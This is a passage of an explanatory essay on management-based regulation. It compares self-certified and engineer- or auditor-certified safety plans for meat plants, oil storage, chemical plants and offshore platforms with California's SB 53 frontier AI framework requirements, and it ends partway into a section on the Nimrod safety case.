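# Self-certified safety plans and third-party sign-off for high-risk AI development

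## Safety plans written by the firms they govern

A safety plan is a document in which the operator of a hazardous business describes what could go wrong and how it will prevent and respond to accidents. Regulators require such plans from chemical plants, meat packers, railways and mines, among others, and the operator usually writes the plan itself. Often a manager also signs a statement that the plan meets the rules and that the firm will carry it out, which is called self-certification or self-attestation. Some regimes add third-party sign-off, in which someone outside the firm signs a judgment of the plan or of how it is carried out. The US oil-spill rule uses an engineer's certification for some facilities and the owner's signature for others. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that follow the same pattern for the companies that build the largest AI models.

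The main argument for a government letting a dangerous business write its own rules is that the alternatives are weak, though the arrangement can look odd.

### Equipment, outcomes or plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether they apply to a firm's planning, its actions or the results, which include side effects such as pollution and injuries. Technology-based regulation applies to actions and prescribes equipment or procedures. Performance-based regulation applies to results, for instance by limiting workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets firms choose how to comply. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must study its own hazards, choose its own controls and write them down, while the regulator sets criteria for what the planning has to cover.

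Rules that prescribe equipment work well when firms are similar and their technology changes little. When firms differ, a single required design will be excessive for some plants and too weak for others, and it gives nobody a reason to look for a better one. Rules that prescribe outcomes avoid both problems, but they work only if the regulator can measure the outcome at a tolerable cost.

Sometimes regulators can neither measure the outcome in time nor prescribe the same equipment for every plant. US meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but meat spoils, and plants sometimes have to ship it before the results come back. Chemical accidents are harder still, because no test exists for the safe handling of chemicals and accidents are rare, so measuring the outcome would mean waiting for one to happen. Plants also differ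 too much for a regulator to prescribe standard equipment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that even among fruit-juice makers, no two used the same combination of ingredients, technique and premises.

Coglianese and Lazer think planning rules are most justified when operations vary between firms or change quickly, and when outcomes are costly to measure. They also assume that the firm can work out at lower cost than the government how its actions lead to harm.

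But a firm that knows more won't necessarily do more, and they use a small model to show why. Planning costs the firm an amount C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative. Until it has planned, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). The government can attach an expected penalty P1 to not planning, and P2 to planning but not following through. Without penalties, a firm plans if E(M) is greater than C and follows through if M is above zero. With penalties, it will carry out even a loss-making plan if the loss is smaller than P2.

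In the easy cases, requiring firms to plan is enough. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to act on the plan, on the theory that firms that look for savings will find some. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that, more often, neither planning nor following through is profitable for the firm, so the regulator has to enforce both.

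Requiring firms to carry out their plans, but not to plan in the first place, can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving worth $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, on which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it has a motive to leave out whatever an inspector would probably miss. The central difficulty with planning rules is that the hazards only the firm can see, which are the reason for letting it write the plan, are also the easiest for it to conceal.

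### From hazard analysis to penalty

Planning regimes follow much the same steps: hazard analysis, written plan, signature, outside check, periodic review, inspection, and penalty. They differ a good deal in the substance of each step, and in some regimes a step has almost none.

Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants, for example, have had to run a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant charts its process and lists the hazards at every stage. It then identifies the critical control points, which are the steps, such as cooking, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each control point, it sets a limit, decides how often staff will check it, and writes down what they will do when a reading is outside the limit.

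The responsible person at the plant signs and dates the plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), that signature means that the plant "accepts and will implement" the plan. Someone must sign again whenever the plan changes, and at least once a year after a reassessment. If a plant fails to develop and implement a proper plan, the government may treat its products as adulterated, which would make them illegal to sell.

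Regimes differ most in how outsiders check the plans. An American meat plant can start working to its plan without anyone's approval, while Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each toxics plan. When Coglianese and Lazer were writing, Canada approved its fish processors' plans in advance, whereas the FDA looked at American processors' plans only afterwards, a difference they attribute to the Canadian agency's larger resources. Inspection varied as much. The US Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in meat plants continuously, while the FDA visited fish processors once a year.

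### Adequate, followed, true

Someone who signs a safety plan can vouch for three separate things. The first is adequacy, whether the plan would keep the risk acceptably low if the firm followed it. The second is adherence, whether the firm does follow it. The third is truth, whether the firm accurately describes the plan and its execution to regulators and the public. The meat rules already separate adequacy from adherence. The eCFR's *Validation, Verification, Reassessment* requires a plant to validate that its plan is adequate to control the hazards it has identified, and separately to verify the plan in operation.

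The distinction matters because an inspector may be able to tell whether a firm follows its plan but not whether the plan is adequate. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, under 1% of all plants, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis, which is the first step in the process, was incomplete. All 47 plants had had government inspectors on site throughout. The inspectors could see whether staff kept to the plan, but they generally lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to judge whether it was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it might take up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

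FDA inspections of fish processors show how hard it is to verify a firm's own records. On about half of the agency's yearly visits, the product line the inspector had picked was not running, so the inspection consisted mainly of reading those records. The inspector could check whether they were complete and consistent, but not whether they described what happened on the line. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic who warned that firms had little reason not to falsify their records, particularly without protection for whistleblowers.

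Yet the food seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the planning rule came in, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections tracked by federal health officials fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. Later research also found improvements. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites one study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules and another that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws.

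So a planning rule can probably do good even where compliance is poor. But the Department of Agriculture could see the improvement because it could test meat in a laboratory, and it had set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the planning rule. A regulator worried about a disaster that has never happened has no such samples to test. It must rely on the plan, the records and the signature, so much more depends on whether they can be trusted.

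### Why AI lawmakers took this route

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, that documents their technical and organisational procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

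California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Thresholds vary between laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that states and countries still disagree on scope and key definitions.

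AI fits the conditions for planning rules fairly well. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for a regulator to prescribe their design, and that harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for outsiders to monitor. Their argument covers all AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software, and parts of it are weaker for frontier developers. The older case for trusting firms rested partly on how many there were. The federal rule that protects workers from chemical accidents, for example, covered more than 25,000 facilities. There are few frontier developers, so a state with the right staff could read every framework closely and even approve each one in advance. A shortage of inspectors is therefore a weaker justification here than it was in fish regulation. The speed of change and the firms' greater knowledge are still good reasons to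 have them write the first draft.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and commissioned an expert report on what to do instead. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 drew heavily on that report and left out many of the earlier bill's stricter requirements, including annual third-party audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when SB 53 made them mandatory. The legislature noted this in its findings and added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

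The phrase usually associated with this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report bases the case for trust on the fact that AI companies know the most about what their models can do and what risks they carry. It bases the case for verification on past industries in which firms understood the risks but did not give the public an honest account of them. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harms of smoking, although their own research had confirmed those harms. ExxonMobil told the public that global warming projections were speculative while its own scientists modelled warming with considerable accuracy. The report concludes that disclosure alone is insufficient and that somebody independent has to be able to check what companies claim.

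*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that lawmakers risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Having developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing information on which to base later rules. If that is the purpose, truthfulness matters even more than it does in a meat plant, because a misleading framework would hide a present danger and also distort the evidence for the next law.

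California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law is much looser about whether the framework is adequate, since the developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the statute sets no level of risk that the framework must achieve. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to commission an audit. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties.

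In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the expert report's three leaders cautiously described the law as one that "moves us towards" their principles. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that verification is of limited use if officials who discover an imminent catastrophe have no emergency powers to deal with it. California has since partly addressed the lack of an outside check. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent third-party assessments of AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

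## The US oil-spill rule: which plans an owner may sign and which need an engineer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets owners of small oil-storage sites certify their own spill plans but requires owners of larger sites to have an engineer certify theirs. These requirements are in the Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure (SPCC) rule, Part 112 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. EPA issued the rule in 1973, and small sites also needed an engineer until a 2006 amendment. Because the rule now includes both arrangements, it shows where a regulator responsible for more than half a million sites drew the line between them and how much assurance each signature provides.

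### Writing the plan and keeping it current

The current text, as of August 2026, is in the eCFR's *Applicability, Definitions, and General Requirements for All Facilities*. The rule covers sites that drill for, store, refine, distribute or use oil, if a harmful spill there could plausibly reach navigable water or the shore. Cooking oil and animal fat count as oil. A site is exempt if it has at most 1,320 gallons of storage above ground and at most 42,000 gallons in completely buried tanks. Containers with a capacity under 55 gallons don't count, and the rest count at full capacity, however little oil they hold. In deciding whether a spill could reach water, the owner must ignore dikes and other man-made barriers, because otherwise a site could escape the rule by relying on equipment the rule is meant to make it maintain.

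Most new sites need a plan before they start operating, though oil producers get six months. The plan describes the site's layout and includes a diagram that marks every fixed container and its contents. Where experience suggests that equipment could fail, the owner predicts how much oil would spill, how fast it would flow and in which direction. The plan also has to cover inspections and tests, security, cleanup, disposal of recovered oil and whom to call. One named person must be accountable for preventing spills, and staff who handle oil must have a briefing at least once a year.

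The rule requires some equipment as well as planning. The main requirement is secondary containment, which is a dike, berm or other barrier that holds the oil when a tank or pipe fails. Owners can choose the type of barrier but generally must have one. This makes the SPCC rule partly technology-based, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, and gives reviewers a definite standard to check a plan against. They can calculate whether a dike would hold the contents of the largest tank, which is much easier than judging a plant's analysis of its own microbial hazards, as meat inspectors had to do.

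A manager senior enough to commit the necessary money and staff must approve the plan, according to the eCFR's *General requirements for Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure Plans*. The owner keeps a complete copy at the site if people work there at least four hours a day, and otherwise at the nearest field office. EPA can ask to see it during working hours, but an ordinary site doesn't send its plan to the agency or notify the agency that it has one.

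The owner must review the plan at least once every five years. If a more effective technology has been proven in the field by the time of the review and would significantly reduce the chance of a spill, the owner must add it to the plan within six months and put it into use within six more. The owner then signs a short statement that the review is complete, saying whether the plan will change. An engineer has to take part only if the review leads to a technical amendment, so a large site that never changes its equipment or procedures might need an engineer only once.

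The owner must also amend the plan after installing a tank, rerouting piping or switching to a different product, if the change materially affects the risk of a spill. The same two six-month deadlines apply.

An owner must report to EPA's regional administrator within 60 days if a single spill puts more than 1,000 gallons in the water, or if two spills within twelve months each put in more than 42 gallons. The report must explain the cause, analyze what failed, and describe what the owner has done about it. The owner must also send a copy to the state. The administrator can then order changes to the plan after giving the owner 30 days to object, and the owner can appeal.

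### Who may sign, and for what

An owner may self-certify if the site passes two tests. Its total aboveground storage must be 10,000 gallons or less, and in the three years before the owner signs it must have had no single spill above 1,000 gallons and no two spills above 42 gallons each within any twelve months. These are the same quantities that trigger a report to the regional administrator. If no single aboveground container is larger than 5,000 gallons, the site is in Tier I and the owner can fill in a template from the back of the regulation. With a larger container it is in Tier II, and the owner has to write a full plan. Everyone else needs a licensed Professional Engineer. (Farms are an exception, since Congress has given them thresholds of their own.)

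EPA's *Is My Facility a "Qualified Facility" under the SPCC Rule?* explains that only oil that reaches navigable water or the shoreline counts towards the spill limits, and that spills caused by natural disasters, war or terrorism don't count. An owner who has spilled 900 gallons into a river once can still self-certify, but one who has spilled 50 gallons twice in a year can't, probably because repeated spills are better evidence of how someone runs a site than a single accident is. The same page warns that some states don't allow self-certification.

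The owner and the engineer sign different statements.

| Subject | Owner who self-certifies | Professional Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Is familiar with it | Is familiar with it |
| The site | Has visited and examined it in person | Has visited and examined it, or sent an agent |
| Standard of the plan | Sound industry practice | Good engineering practice and the requirements of the rule |
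| Inspections and tests | Procedures exist | Procedures exist |
| Adequacy | No separate statement | The plan is adequate for the facility |
| Execution | Will fully implement the plan; management approves and has committed the resources | No statement |
| Eligibility | The site meets the size and spill limits | Does not apply |

The engineer vouches that the plan is adequate, while an owner who self-certifies vouches mainly for adherence to it. At a large site, the engineer's certificate doesn't reduce the owner's legal duty to carry out the plan, but it also doesn't cover what the staff will do after the engineer's visit. Only government inspectors check that from outside.

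The rule on site visits is stricter for owners than for engineers. An engineer may send an agent to look at the site, but EPA's *Visit and examination requirements for SPCC self-certification* says that a self-certifying owner must go in person and cannot send an employee or agent. This makes some sense, because the owner needs no professional training and is qualified mainly by knowing the site.

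Owners who certify their own plans also have less freedom to depart from the rule's requirements. With an engineer's certificate, an owner can depart from many of the technical requirements by explaining why and showing that another method protects the environment equally well. The owner can also omit secondary containment where it is impracticable, if the plan explains why, the site periodically tests its tanks and piping, and the owner has a contingency plan and commits in writing the people and equipment to clean up a spill. A Tier I owner who uses the template can do neither. A Tier II owner can do both, but only if an engineer visits, reviews that part of the plan and certifies it in writing. An owner can therefore sign alone while the plan follows the standard requirements, but an engineer must make any judgment that an alternative is just as safe.

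Similarly, an engineer must certify later technical changes to an engineer-certified plan, but not administrative ones. EPA's *SPCC change in ownership* gives a new owner's name as an example of an administrative change, and defines a non-technical change as one that doesn't require good engineering practice. According to EPA's *PE certifying a technical amendment*, an engineer certifying a technical change has to inspect and certify only the part that changed, and is responsible only for that part. After twenty years, a plan could therefore have certificates from several engineers, none of whom has checked how the newer parts work with the older ones. The five-year review, which the owner conducts, is the opportunity to check this.

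### Three invented sites

A bus company has a depot beside a river, with one 4,000-gallon diesel tank, one 2,000-gallon tank and ten 55-gallon drums of lubricating oil. The total is 6,550 gallons, because the fuel tanks on the buses don't count. The depot has never had a spill and its largest container is below 5,000 gallons, so it is in Tier I. The owner walks round the site, completes the template and signs it. She needs a barrier around the largest tank that would hold all 4,000 gallons, plus room for rain. If she decides that there is no space for one, she can no longer use the template and needs an engineer.

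A snack factory stores frying oil in an 8,000-gallon tank and a 1,500-gallon tank, 9,500 gallons in all. Last year a hose burst and spilled 1,500 gallons, but the factory's record is still clean because only the 30 gallons that reached the creek count. The 8,000-gallon tank puts the factory in Tier II, and its owner can write and sign a full plan. The following spring he adds a 1,000-gallon tank, which brings the total to 10,500 gallons and puts the factory over the limit for owner-signed plans. He has six months to prepare and implement a plan that covers all the oil on the site and that an engineer has certified.

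A marina has two 3,000-gallon fuel tanks and an engineer-certified plan, which its owner wants to replace with the template to save money. The marina is easily small enough to qualify, but it spilled 50 gallons into the harbour in March of last year and another 50 in October. Because both spills exceeded 42 gallons and happened within twelve months, she can't self-certify. She should also have reported them to EPA within 60 days. If nothing else happens, she can sign for herself once the March spill is more than three years old. A neighbouring marina with the same tanks and equally careless staff could self-certify today if it happened to have had no such spills.

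### The sites that must also answer to EPA

Owners of the sites that could do the most damage need more than an engineer's signature. They must also write a facility response plan and send it to EPA. This requirement applies to sites that store at least 42,000 gallons and transfer oil over water, and to sites that store at least 1 million gallons and meet a further condition, such as that a spill could shut down a public drinking-water intake. Together these are less than 1% of the sites the rule covers. EPA staff review every response plan they receive, but only the plans for the most dangerous of these sites need approval.

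Yet the owner decides whether the site belongs in this group, and some owners evidently get it wrong or don't tell the agency. *EPA Needs to Further Improve How It Manages Its Oil Pollution Prevention* (2012), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, reports that staff in the agency's north-western region estimated there were 450 to 500 such sites and thought another 225 to 250 were operating without having submitted a plan. If they were right, owners had left about a third of the region's highest-risk sites out of the only tier in which the government reads the plan.

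### What inspectors found

EPA has never been able to properly measure how well owners comply, because it doesn't know who most of them are. *Aboveground Oil Storage Tanks* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that EPA looked for sites in spill reports, referrals from states, internet searches and the Yellow Pages. EPA estimated that the rule covered about 571,000 sites in 2005. Its regional offices inspected 3,359 of them in fiscal years 2004 to 2006, well under 1%, which works out to about one inspection per site every 500 years.

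In 2006, EPA had only 95 people carrying out inspections, including contractors, and 63 of them spent less than a quarter of their time on the programme. GAO had recommended a national inventory of tanks as early as 1989. Without one, EPA could rank by risk only the sites it had already found. Five of the six states whose tank programmes GAO studied in 2008 already required owners to register their tanks, so those states could inspect every site or pick out the riskiest.

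Four years later, little had changed. The EPA Office of Inspector General counted about 3,700 inspections in fiscal years 2007 to 2010, compared with a new estimate of 640,000 sites. The agency's regional databases held fewer than 25,000 records, around 4% of that estimate. Inspectors in New Mexico found 45 unknown oil and gas sites while visiting known ones, and in some cases EPA learned that a site existed only after it spilled oil.

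About 55% of the sites inspected in those four years were out of compliance. That figure may not hold for all 640,000, because the inspected sites weren't a purely random sample. EPA's archived page *Oil Spill Prevention Compliance Monitoring* lists three reasons for an inspection: a complaint or tip, random selection, or a recent spill. Tips and spills lead inspectors to bad sites, which would push the rate up. But the true rate could also be higher than 55%, because owners whom EPA has never contacted may well comply less often than those it has. Some of them have probably never heard of the rule.

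The Inspector General's staff also read 20 plans from the south-central region that includes Texas and Louisiana, 14 from sites they picked themselves and six that the regional office supplied. Eleven lacked something important. Some had no evidence of management approval, some named nobody as accountable for preventing spills, and some had an incomplete diagram or none. Anyone with a checklist could find these gaps at a desk. The staff visited none of the sites, so they could not check whether the dikes were where the diagrams showed them. They also warned that 20 plans were not a valid statistical sample.

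Partly in response to that report, EPA later examined its own inspection files. Its *Quality and Consistency Review of SPCC and FRP Plans* (2021) covers 120 sites from fiscal years 2018 and 2019. Ten had no plan, and the plans at the other 110 averaged four deficiencies each. EPA included only sites where inspectors had already found something wrong, so these numbers don't measure how common bad plans are. Many owners had no record of a five-year review or had failed to amend the plan when they should have. Other plans omitted containment for piping, omitted tank testing, or didn't demonstrate that the barriers were large enough.

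An engineer who certifies a plan is supposed to catch this last group of faults, by checking that the plan deals with piping, tank tests and the size of the barriers. The owner, not the engineer, is to blame if the plan isn't reviewed in later years. The sample leaned towards large sites, which need an engineer, and EPA saw no noticeable difference in the types of deficiency between sites of different capacity, so engineers had probably certified a fair number of these defective plans. But the published figures don't separate engineer-certified plans from self-certified ones, so they can't show whether plans got worse when EPA stopped requiring an engineer's certification for small sites. The Inspector General objected to that change on principle, because the engineer had provided "an element of accountability" that the plan contained what the rule required.

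Penalties for violations were usually small. At the time of the 2008 audit, EPA offered quick settlements of $500 to $2,500 for minor, easily corrected violations, on condition that the owner fixed the problem promptly. It resolved roughly 72% of oil-pollution violations this way between 2005 and 2010. The agency could impose fines of up to $157,500 without going to court.

### Why a small site's signature may be enough

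Because inspections are so rare, the case for self-certification rests mostly on the small amount of oil involved. An owner who self-certifies may store at most 10,000 gallons above ground. In EPA's 2021 review, owners of sites with response plans had to plan for worst-case spills that averaged more than 3 million gallons. When a tank collapsed near Pittsburgh in 1988, 1 million gallons went into the Monongahela River, a hundred times the self-certification limit. If EPA is wrong to trust a small owner, the damage is local and can be cleaned up.

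Spills are also hard to hide. Oil leaves a film on water that neighbours can see and report, which is why a clean record can serve as an entry test. The test isn't demanding, since a site with a one-in-twenty chance of a disqualifying spill each year would still have about an 86% chance of three clean years. A clean record also doesn't rule out problems that haven't yet caused a spill. The plan is supposed to prevent failures such as an untested tank or an undersized dike, but these can exist for decades without anyone outside the firm knowing.

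Where more oil could escape, an engineer must certify the plan. EPA's *PE certification and applying PE's seal* explains that the engineer must do this in the manner state law prescribes, which in some states means applying an official seal. State boards issue engineers' licences and can revoke them, and losing a licence would cost an engineer far more than one client's fee. That gives the engineer a reason to refuse a bad plan even when the owner is paying. But a board can act only if someone brings it the plan, and if EPA doesn't know the site exists, that will probably happen only after a spill.

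## Chemical plants, offshore platforms and aircraft: outside checks on the operator's plan

An engineer who certifies an oil-spill plan might visit the site only once. Some industries get more scrutiny than that. American chemical plants must audit themselves every three years, and under a rule due to start in 2027, they would have to hire an outside auditor after an accident. Offshore operators in American waters have an outside audit on a fixed cycle. In British waters, a platform can't operate until the regulator has accepted the operator's argument that it is safe. To certify new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies partly on the manufacturer's employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf.

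### Chemical plants: an auditor after the accident

EPA's Risk Management Program (40 CFR Part 68) applies to plants that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the programme, the owner models a worst-case release, reviews past accidents, assesses the hazards, and sets up programmes to prevent and respond to releases. The owner then sends EPA a summary, called a risk management plan. EPA therefore has a register of these plants, which listed 11,510 in 2023. It never had one for oil-storage sites.

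A process faces minimal requirements if its worst release could not reach a school, hospital or other public place and it has had no accident with off-site effects in five years. Since 1996, owners of all other processes have had to certify that they comply, based on an audit every three years. Someone who knows the process has to take part in the audit, but can be a plant employee. The owner writes up the findings, decides how to respond to each, corrects the deficiencies and keeps the two latest reports.

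EPA still believes that some plants audit themselves badly. Both EPA and the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, have named poor audits as a factor that made past accidents more severe. So in 2024 EPA adopted a rule that would require a plant to bring in an outside auditor after a single reportable accident. A reportable accident is, roughly, one that kills or injures people, forces neighbours to evacuate or stay indoors, or does significant damage.

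The owner would choose and pay the auditor, who would have to meet tests of competence and independence. For two years after the audit, nobody on the outside team could take a job with the audited firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends cooling-off periods for AI auditors, covering moves in both directions between auditor and audited firm.

The 2024 rule also lets a regulator demand an outside audit where it sees conditions that could lead to a release. This is the rule's only provision that can bring in an outsider before something goes wrong.

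None of these audit requirements has taken effect. EPA first adopted outside audits in January 2017 but rescinded them in December 2019, before any plant had to comply. The compliance dates would have fallen in 2021 or 2022, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The 2024 version has a compliance date of 10 May 2027, but in February 2026 EPA proposed to change it again. One option would scrap the outside audits. The other would limit them to plants with two accidents in five years, make those plants send EPA data on the results, and end the requirement after ten years. Under either option, regulators would lose the power to demand an audit because of dangerous conditions, although EPA would still use outside audits in settlements with violators.

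Comments closed on 11 May 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The campaign group Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal in late September (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*), and EPA does not seem to have finalised it by early December. The 2027 date stands until EPA does so.

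EPA's main argument for scrapping outside audits is that it has no figures showing they increase compliance. It says the outside audits it has required in settlements brought clear benefits, but there were only a handful. It also worries that there may be too few qualified auditors, and that a poor audit could divert a plant's safety staff to trivial recommendations. But EPA lacks the figures largely because it withdrew the first rule before it started. Scrapping the audits would also save industry only about $7.5 million a year, roughly 3% of the savings EPA expects from the whole proposal.

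Plants did become safer under self-audits. Owners reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall from about 1.2 per hundred plants to 0.7. EPA takes this as a sign that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. That may be right, but the figures depend on owners reporting their own accidents, and EPA is asking for comment on stricter treatment of plants it catches failing to report. The remaining accidents still matter, and Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at these plants since 2004.

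EPA also argues that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident, so auditing every plant after its first would waste effort. But in EPA's own figures, a first accident seems to be a fairly good predictor. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 279, or 35%, had another within ten years. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 plants had at least one accident, or about 6% of those on the register. A plant that had already had an accident was therefore more than five times as likely as the average plant to have one in the next decade. Some of that difference must come from size and complexity, but it still makes sense to audit a large, complex plant that has had an accident.

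The ten-year trial in the second option would produce some evidence, though perhaps not enough. Only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. At that rate the trial would cover little more than a hundred plants in ten years, and most of them might have no further accident whatever the auditors did. EPA had the same problem in New Jersey, which already required plants to consider safer technology. The state's plants in the relevant industries had between zero and two accidents a year, too few for EPA to tell whether the requirement worked.

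### American offshore platforms: an auditor every three years

In April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Until then the federal government had only encouraged offshore operators to adopt a formal safety management system. That October it made one compulsory (30 CFR Part 250, Subpart S).

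The operator writes the system, which covers hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, maintenance, control of changes, emergency plans and accident investigations. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, can ask to see it but doesn't approve it in advance. A 2013 amendment gave everyone on a platform authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.

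The same amendment required audits led by an accredited outside firm. The first comes within two years of the operator starting its system, and later ones at least every three years. The operator sends the regulator an audit plan beforehand, and afterwards the findings and a schedule for correcting any problems found. The auditors must visit at least 15% of the operator's facilities. The team leader can't be affiliated with the operator, but other members can be the operator's employees.

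The operator picks the audit firm and pays it. Accreditation is supposed to stop operators from picking an incompetent firm, but the Center for Offshore Safety, which has accredited the auditors, was created by the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. The regulator can send its own staff to observe an audit, and can order an extra one at the operator's expense if an inspection or accident raises concerns. If the regulator finds serious shortcomings, it can impose penalties, shut down equipment or a platform, and ultimately disqualify the operator from working offshore.

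Critics have focused on what auditors look for. A National Academies committee warned in 2012 that inspectors using a pass-or-fail checklist could not tell whether a firm managed its risks well. In its 2016 findings on Deepwater Horizon, the Chemical Safety Board objected that the American rules set no target for how low the risk must be. An auditor can confirm that an operator carried out a hazard analysis and acted on it, but the remaining risk might still be far higher than necessary.

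There seems to be no convincing estimate of how many accidents the audits have prevented. The absence of another accident like Deepwater Horizon in American waters since 2010 is weak evidence that they work. The previous blowout of national importance was off Santa Barbara in 1969, so the industry had already gone 41 years between such accidents without compulsory audits.

### The British safety case: permission before operation

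On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its pressure-relief valve. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system that should have prevented this. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier and had not noticed how badly it worked. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that such inspections were too superficial to reveal much about the platform's safety.

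Cullen's 1990 report led Britain to require a safety case for every offshore installation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough. The operator writes it, or the owner if the installation is a mobile drilling rig. It must show that the firm has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

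That phrase has a fairly definite meaning in British law: a firm must take a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an explosion would kill 50 people, and a blast wall would cut the chance of one from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 50,000. Over 25 years the wall would save an average of 50 × 0.00008 × 25, or 0.1 lives. At £2 million a life, roughly the value British officials use, that is worth £200,000. The operator would have to build the wall if it cost £300,000, which is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £20 million. The least certain number in this calculation is the 1 in 10,000, because someone has to estimate it for an event that has probably never happened on that platform.

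The regulator, which the Health and Safety Executive runs jointly with an environmental agency, assesses the case and questions the operator about it. The platform can't start operating until the regulator accepts the case. The operator needs acceptance again for any material change, and must review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator chooses its own assessors and charges the operator fees to cover their costs.

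A separate check covers equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse, such as fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The operator lists these parts, and an independent verifier reviews the list and examines whether the parts are suitable and in good condition. The operator picks and pays the verifier, who can't be responsible for the equipment and must be independent enough of the firm's line management to be objective. If the verifier has reservations, the operator must record them and what it did in response, so that a government inspector can read both later. Inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately with a prohibition notice.

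The British regime deals more directly with adequacy than any other in this section. An American offshore auditor checks whether the firm has the required system and uses it, while the British regulator must also decide whether the measures in the safety case are good enough.

No platform in British waters has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s. But British oil and gas production fell steeply over much of the same period, and the government introduced other safety rules after Piper Alpha, so safety cases can't explain the whole improvement. An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations that all had one, and found safety-critical equipment in poor condition on many of them.

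### The Nimrod Review and the paperwork problem

The best-known criticism of safety cases came from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. Little more than a year before the fire, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case meant to find such dangers.

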